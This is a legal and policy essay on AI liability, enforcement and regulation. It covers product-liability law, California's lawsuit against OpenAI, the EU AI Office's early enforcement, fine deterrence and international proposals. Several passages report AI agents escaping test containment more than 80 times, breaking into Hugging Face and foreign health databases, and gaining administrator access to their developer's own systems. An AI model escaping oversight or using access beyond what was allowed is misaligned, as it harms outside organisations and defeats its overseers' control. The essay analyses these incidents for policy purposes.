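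Congress faced this difficulty with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage, and companies didn't want to build reactors without more cover. The Price-Anderson Act dealt with this through layers of cover. Today the operator of a large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide what to do for any remaining victims. In a major accident operators must also give up some of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

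The shared layer gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, which could be useful among AI developers that compete to release models first. But it would be harder to fund for AI because there are only five frontier developers. Each would have to promise $3.2 billion to reach $16 billion, which would still cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the public bears the risk above $16 billion and operators don't pay for that protection. An AI version could keep the insurance and the shared layer without the cap. The money would still run out in a large enough disaster, but all of the developer's assets would be at risk before it did.

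### New liability laws in Europe and America

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles whether software is a product by expressly including software and AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Injured people can bring claims themselves under the directive, whereas officials enforce the Cyber Resilience Act.

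A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A company can be liable for a defect that it introduced in an update or failed to fix with one, and it can't exclude this liability in its licence.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case, which is especially hard when nobody fully understands the model. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

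Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property and data used only for work aren't covered. If a frontier model helped a criminal shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim against the developer, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income under the directive. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

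The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more kinds of harm, such as discrimination, through claims based on fault. It would often have let courts presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty led to the AI output that did the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

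In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products across the United States. People could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The federal and state attorneys general could sue too, and a developer couldn't use its terms to make customers waive their rights. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the new Congress meets in January and would then have to be reintroduced.

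### Is a chatbot a product?

Meanwhile, American judges have had to answer the question case by case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that its app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, a ruling that Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) calls the first of its kind.

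Conway treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas or expressions it produced, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains. Under this test, a missing age check is a design defect, while a bad idea in an answer is closer to the mushroom encyclopedia. Conway was also not persuaded that the output was constitutionally protected speech, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported.

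Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces the reasoning to lawsuits over social media addiction, where judges had begun to look at particular features instead of asking whether a whole platform was a product. But the *Garcia* ruling only allowed the case to continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The larger test is in San Francisco, where a court is handling twelve product liability suits over ChatGPT together. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in that litigation, and the National Law Review notes that a court's acceptance of this description would decide the matter. In May 2026, Google argued similarly in a suit over another suicide that a chatbot's changing outputs don't suit product liability law (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google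 Says* (2026)).

Cases about crime involve harms closer to those that frontier laws address. Three suits allege that ChatGPT contributed to a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A developer could raise the same defence if somebody used its model to help make a weapon. Under *Garcia*, the victims would do better to argue that the company designed its filters badly than that the model's answer was defective.

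States are suing as well. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)). Eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and Texas followed that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These suits are mainly about how chatbots affect their users, while California's is about what a developer did before it had a product to sell.

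### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some oversight of OpenAI. In 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarizing a Politico report). In September 2026 the state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

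The state alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16, just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two general laws on its first page, neither of them SB 53.

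The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says the company instead deliberately removed safeguards during testing, used an environment it knew to be flawed, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

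The second theory is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a government stop an activity that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. Polluting a river is a typical example. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments are a nuisance because they pose a continuing danger to any computer on the internet. To show the break-in wasn't isolated, the state lists other alleged attacks, including one on foreign government databases of health information and one that gave agents administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

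Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, KSL). The state also seeks civil penalties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) says the state wants damages, but the complaint's title doesn't list them and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for them. Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover its losses.

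The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. OpenAI could owe up to $200,000 if the judge counted each of 80 losses of control, or up to $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million misled Californians.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Lecher (2026) notes in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that OpenAI had promised in August more isolated test environments, less internet access for models and more computing power for monitoring them. The court has not yet ruled on any of the state's claims.

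The deception claim looks more conventional than the nuisance claim, because the state can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, warning that nuisance law could otherwise cover almost any product. OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem the state wants a judge to stop.

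### Old law in a new gap

California's general laws could apply to the break-in because they contain no definition of an AI accident that it had to meet. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, while the Unfair Competition Law requires no injury. This supports Chisholm's and Teachout's view that existing law can deal with more AI harms than people assume.

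Litigation also has drawbacks. The state spent months seeking the facts and says it still doesn't have them, whereas SB 53 could have required a report within 15 days if its definition had covered the event. A court order would bind only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. A judge would have to decide how a laboratory should contain its models, using evidence from two opposing sides and without a settled technical standard. A deception claim works only against a company that has made promises, though SB 53 helps by making large developers publish some.

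At the press conference, Bonta said that companies shouldn't build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, and that the same simple rule applies to a car or a toy. But cars and toys also have detailed federal safety standards, which a court can use to judge whether a maker was careful enough.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in 1984. Liability works better when the company knows more about the danger than the government does, and it costs little when nobody gets hurt. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for the harm or could probably escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. For example, a developer could easily escape a lawsuit because victims may never find out which model a criminal used.

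Lawsuits are also a poor way to prevent a first disaster. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A private plaintiff in federal court must normally show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. A state bringing a nuisance claim has more freedom, but even California acted only after an attack.

Rules and liability can cover each other's gaps. A rule can require monitoring and secure test environments whether or not a company expects to be sued. Liability gives the company a reason to deal with dangers that regulators didn't foresee. Incident reports and audits can supply evidence that victims would otherwise never see. Florida's attorney general evidently doesn't think lawsuits are enough, since he has proposed a new law with heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots play a role in crimes (Law360's *Fla.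 AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

Opponents can fairly object that liability sometimes drives useful products off the market. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits over side effects led several American vaccine makers to stop production. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring a finding of fault. Open-ended liability would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models because they can't recall a model after releasing it.

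Anyone who combines the two also has to decide whether following the rules protects a company from being sued. If it does, the company can better predict its liability, but it has less reason to do more than the rules require. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most state injury claims over medical devices with full FDA approval, because Congress had overridden conflicting state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient who had lost an arm keep her award against a drug maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had written no such override for prescription drugs, so the Court had to infer what Congress had intended.

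## Enforcing the rules and keeping them up to date

A legal duty is likely to change a company's behavior only if the company would lose more by breaking it than by obeying it. That depends on whether anyone would notice the breach, whether an authority would punish it, and whether the punishment would outweigh the company's gain.

### Finding out about a breach

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic learned of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's announcement. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

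The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, now has three other ways to hear about problems. Anyone can file a complaint, companies that build products on someone else's model have their own reporting channel, and people who work with AI developers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. But Kodama and Chen explain that the EU's protection against retaliation covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Most frontier developers are American, so many of the people who know most about the models lack this protection. The Code of Practice's signatories have promised not to retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities.

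The FRONTIER Act would get more incidents reported than the state laws do. The U.S. House text counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. Members of the public could also file reports, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the break-in.

### Who can act on it

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but can't sue the company under it. The current attorney general seems willing to act, though a successor might not be. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office said it was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with state law.

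The FRONTIER Act would spread the power to sue more widely, to the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. But a federal case would pause any state case over the same violations. A US attorney general who was friendly with a developer could therefore stall a strong case from California by filing a weak one.

The bill also does little to set up the office that would run the system, a weakness noted in the LessWrong critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. One line in the bill's definitions creates the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, and the fees that official may charge cover only the cost of a register of developers. The bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

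### Comparing the fine with the gain

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the likely punishment against the profit when they decide whether to break a law. On that view, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of being caught and punished, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue has a 10% chance of being caught. Skipping a round of promised safety tests would let it release a model early and earn an extra $20 million.

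| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% | Chance of being caught that would cancel a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | None; the fine is too small |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | $9 million | 22% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | 3.3% |

Only the EU fine would deter this company if it had a 10% chance of being caught. It takes in about $55 million a day, so California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

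The legal texts support these figures, with some qualifications. California's $1 million is the maximum fine for each violation, and the amount depends on severity. The state could allege several violations at once, but at a 10% chance of being caught, it would take 200 to cancel the gain. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but even that amount would have made the expected fine only $1 million.

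The EU limits fines to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the limit for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must keep the fine proportionate.

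The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately, which works well for a missing safety framework or a late incident report, but it is less clear how many days of violation a single false statement would count as. Unlike California's fines, the Act's fines would apply to every frontier developer, including a startup with no revenue. The penalty for failing to register is far lower, at $10,000 a day, so a large developer could run an unregistered model for 90 days and owe at most $900,000.

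A company caught breaking the rules may lose customers as well as being fined, and a court order can hurt it more than a fine. The FRONTIER Act would let the government ask a judge to order compliance, and the EU can have a model withdrawn from sale. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which is one more reason for California to use its older laws against OpenAI.

Raising the chance of being caught can deter violations as much as raising the fine. If whistleblowers and incident reports raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty under the FRONTIER Act would rise from $9 million to $45 million, more than the $20 million gain. In California, the expected penalty would rise to only $500,000.

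### The EU AI Office's first four months

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Christoph, it can first demand documents, then evaluate the model (with access to the source code if necessary), and finally order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can make them binding and drop the matter.

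Large developers had been slow to cooperate before then. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that they were hesitant to share information, although some smaller developers had been forthcoming.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the Commission asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name them, and it left out some other developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

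In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had broken into outside organizations during tests. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

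The Commission may struggle to show that the Act covers the break-ins, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Stanciuc reports that treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research might get around this exemption. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

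A case over how a company answers a request for information could be easier to win. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, as one that breaks the safety rules. Christoph says the maximum for ignoring a request is 1%, but the official text has no such lower limit. California says OpenAI answered its subpoena with little more than public material, which would be much riskier to do in the EU.

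The office has few people for this work. Before the office's powers took effect in August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. By either count, the unit is much smaller than Britain's AISI, which cannot fine anybody. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

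The Commission's record with social media suggests that fines will take a long time. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, within months of the Digital Services Act applying to the largest platforms, and didn't fine the company until December 2025. A case against OpenAI opened this winter and moving at the same speed would end around the start of 2029, after OpenAI had released many new models. Christoph argues that early cases can still change behaviour, because platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers.

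### Broad principles that become rules

A legislature can update a law by passing another one. California's attorney general and a state senator are already proposing stronger rules, including "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. But a new bill takes time and may not pass, so drafters also look for ways to change the requirements without another vote.

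One way to keep AI law up to date is to put a broad principle in the law and let a regulator fill in the details. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that requires developers to follow a particular test procedure. Rules tell a company exactly what to do and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the letter of the rule without considering its purpose. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work best.

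Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and outside experts closely supervise how developers apply them. Governments should urgently build up their expertise in the meantime, and the requirements should probably become more specific as they learn. Some duties can become specific sooner than others. A regulator might already be able to write a detailed rule for storing model weights, but not for measuring loss of control.

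This advice rests on stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If developers know the most but have reason to do too little, the approach depends on supervision. California gives companies freedom without much supervision, since no official has to approve a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the recommendation. An official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have to review them every year.

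Principles can be too vague to enforce. From the end of 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, and drivers only had to go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Police ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a clear, dry road. In 1998 the state's highest court threw out his conviction because the law didn't tell drivers what speed was illegal, and the legislature then set a limit of 75. An AI developer fined for a model that wasn't "safe" could challenge the fine on the same grounds.

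### Thresholds and technical standards

A legislature can also write a number into the law and let an official change it. The FRONTIER Act would require an under secretary to review its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to set each threshold at the level that best separates dangerous developers from harmless ones, taking into account that algorithms are becoming more efficient. More efficient algorithms often call for a lower compute threshold, but the bill only lets the official raise thresholds.

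Rulemaking is also slow. The official would have to publish a proposal, take comments, publish the final version and then wait at least 180 days for it to take effect. If drafting and consultation took a year, a new threshold would apply about eighteen months after work on it began. At the rate of recent years, training compute for leading models would grow eight- to elevenfold in that time.

Technical standards can be much more detailed than a statute, and engineers can revise them without asking a legislature. But the committees that write them can be very slow, and the EU had to delay its rules for high-risk AI while it waited for standards. These committees also rely on experts from the companies that will have to follow the standards.

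A law can refer to whatever is good practice at the time instead of naming a standard. The FRONTIER Act would make developers explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices, so the requirement would rise as the industry improved, but it would stay low if the whole industry was careless. Judge Learned Hand faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a 1928 storm. A weather broadcast would have warned them, but few tugs carried reliable radios at the time. Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

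### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says the June draft's two sections on frontier developers would have expired after three years. Such a limit is attractive if lawmakers think much of what they write now will look mistaken by 2029.

A useful law with an expiry date can lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. In July 2023 the American programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed, and federal inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. An expiry date also strengthens a law's opponents, who only have to prevent a vote. Lawmakers could get much of the benefit of an expiry date with less risk by requiring a public review on a fixed date and keeping the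 law in force until they change it.

### Regulatory markets

In 2019 the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a "regulatory market" for AI. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results.

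The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations are a version of this idea. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing them instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Unlike most statutes, the bill would require each verifier to have a plan for keeping its tests up to date, and a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

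But developers may prefer the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 of these securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. The pressure to be lenient could be worse in AI because verifiers would have so few customers. If three verifiers shared five developers, a verifier that upset one of them might lose half its income. The government would also need enough expertise to notice that a verifier had become too lenient, and a shortage of that expertise is one of the main reasons for using private verifiers.

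### When a rule reaches foreign developers

A government can enforce its rules against a foreign company that wants something from it, usually access to customers. The EU's rules cover a developer anywhere in the world if it puts its model on the European market. A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, whom the Commission can contact. If the company earns revenue in Europe, the Commission can also put pressure on it by threatening that revenue.

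Such a rule can have effects well beyond the EU. A company trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so it will probably protect the weights everywhere to the strictest standard that any of those countries sets. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It is weaker for measures that a company can apply in some countries and not others. For example, a developer might test a model for manipulation before releasing it in Europe and skip the tests elsewhere.

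A company can also respond to regulation by not offering its models where the rules apply. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, didn't allow people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that could interpret images. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. But the weights were on the internet, and a licence can't stop somebody in Berlin from downloading a copy that another user has posted.

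Rules are hardest to enforce for downloadable models. If a developer has no office, sales or property in a country, a fine there is mostly symbolic, because courts rarely collect another government's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in "foreign commerce", but an American official would still need a way to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory.

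A government has more control over people in its own territory. It can forbid local cloud companies from offering a foreign model, or hospitals and banks from using it. That would reduce careless use, but do very little to stop a criminal with a copy on a private computer. A government can also restrict exports of the chips that a foreign developer needs for its next model, but that comes too late for a model the developer has already released.

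### The international proposals of November 2026

Only an agreement between governments could apply the same duties to American, European and Chinese developers. Three proposals in November 2026 aimed to increase cooperation, but none is binding so far.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a company could skip testing it considered inappropriate without breaking its promise. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be more useful, because developers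 could check their own test environments after a model broke out of someone else's.

On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't order governments to do anything. Even if they met the deadline, the framework would bind them only if they wrote it as a treaty and ratified it. The EU took just over three years to agree on the AI Act, even though its members already had a common parliament and court.

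A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It wants to use that position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). G20 agreements are political promises without legal force. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Waiting for them would leave AISI without a legal right to test models, though Parliament could grant that right without any other country's agreement.

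The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that haven't joined, which gave them a strong reason to join. Its members can also tighten the limits on those chemicals by a vote that binds all of them, without ratifying a new treaty. Customs officers can find a cylinder of banned gas at a port, but model weights cross borders over the internet, so an AI treaty with similar trade limits would have to apply them to something physical, most likely chips.
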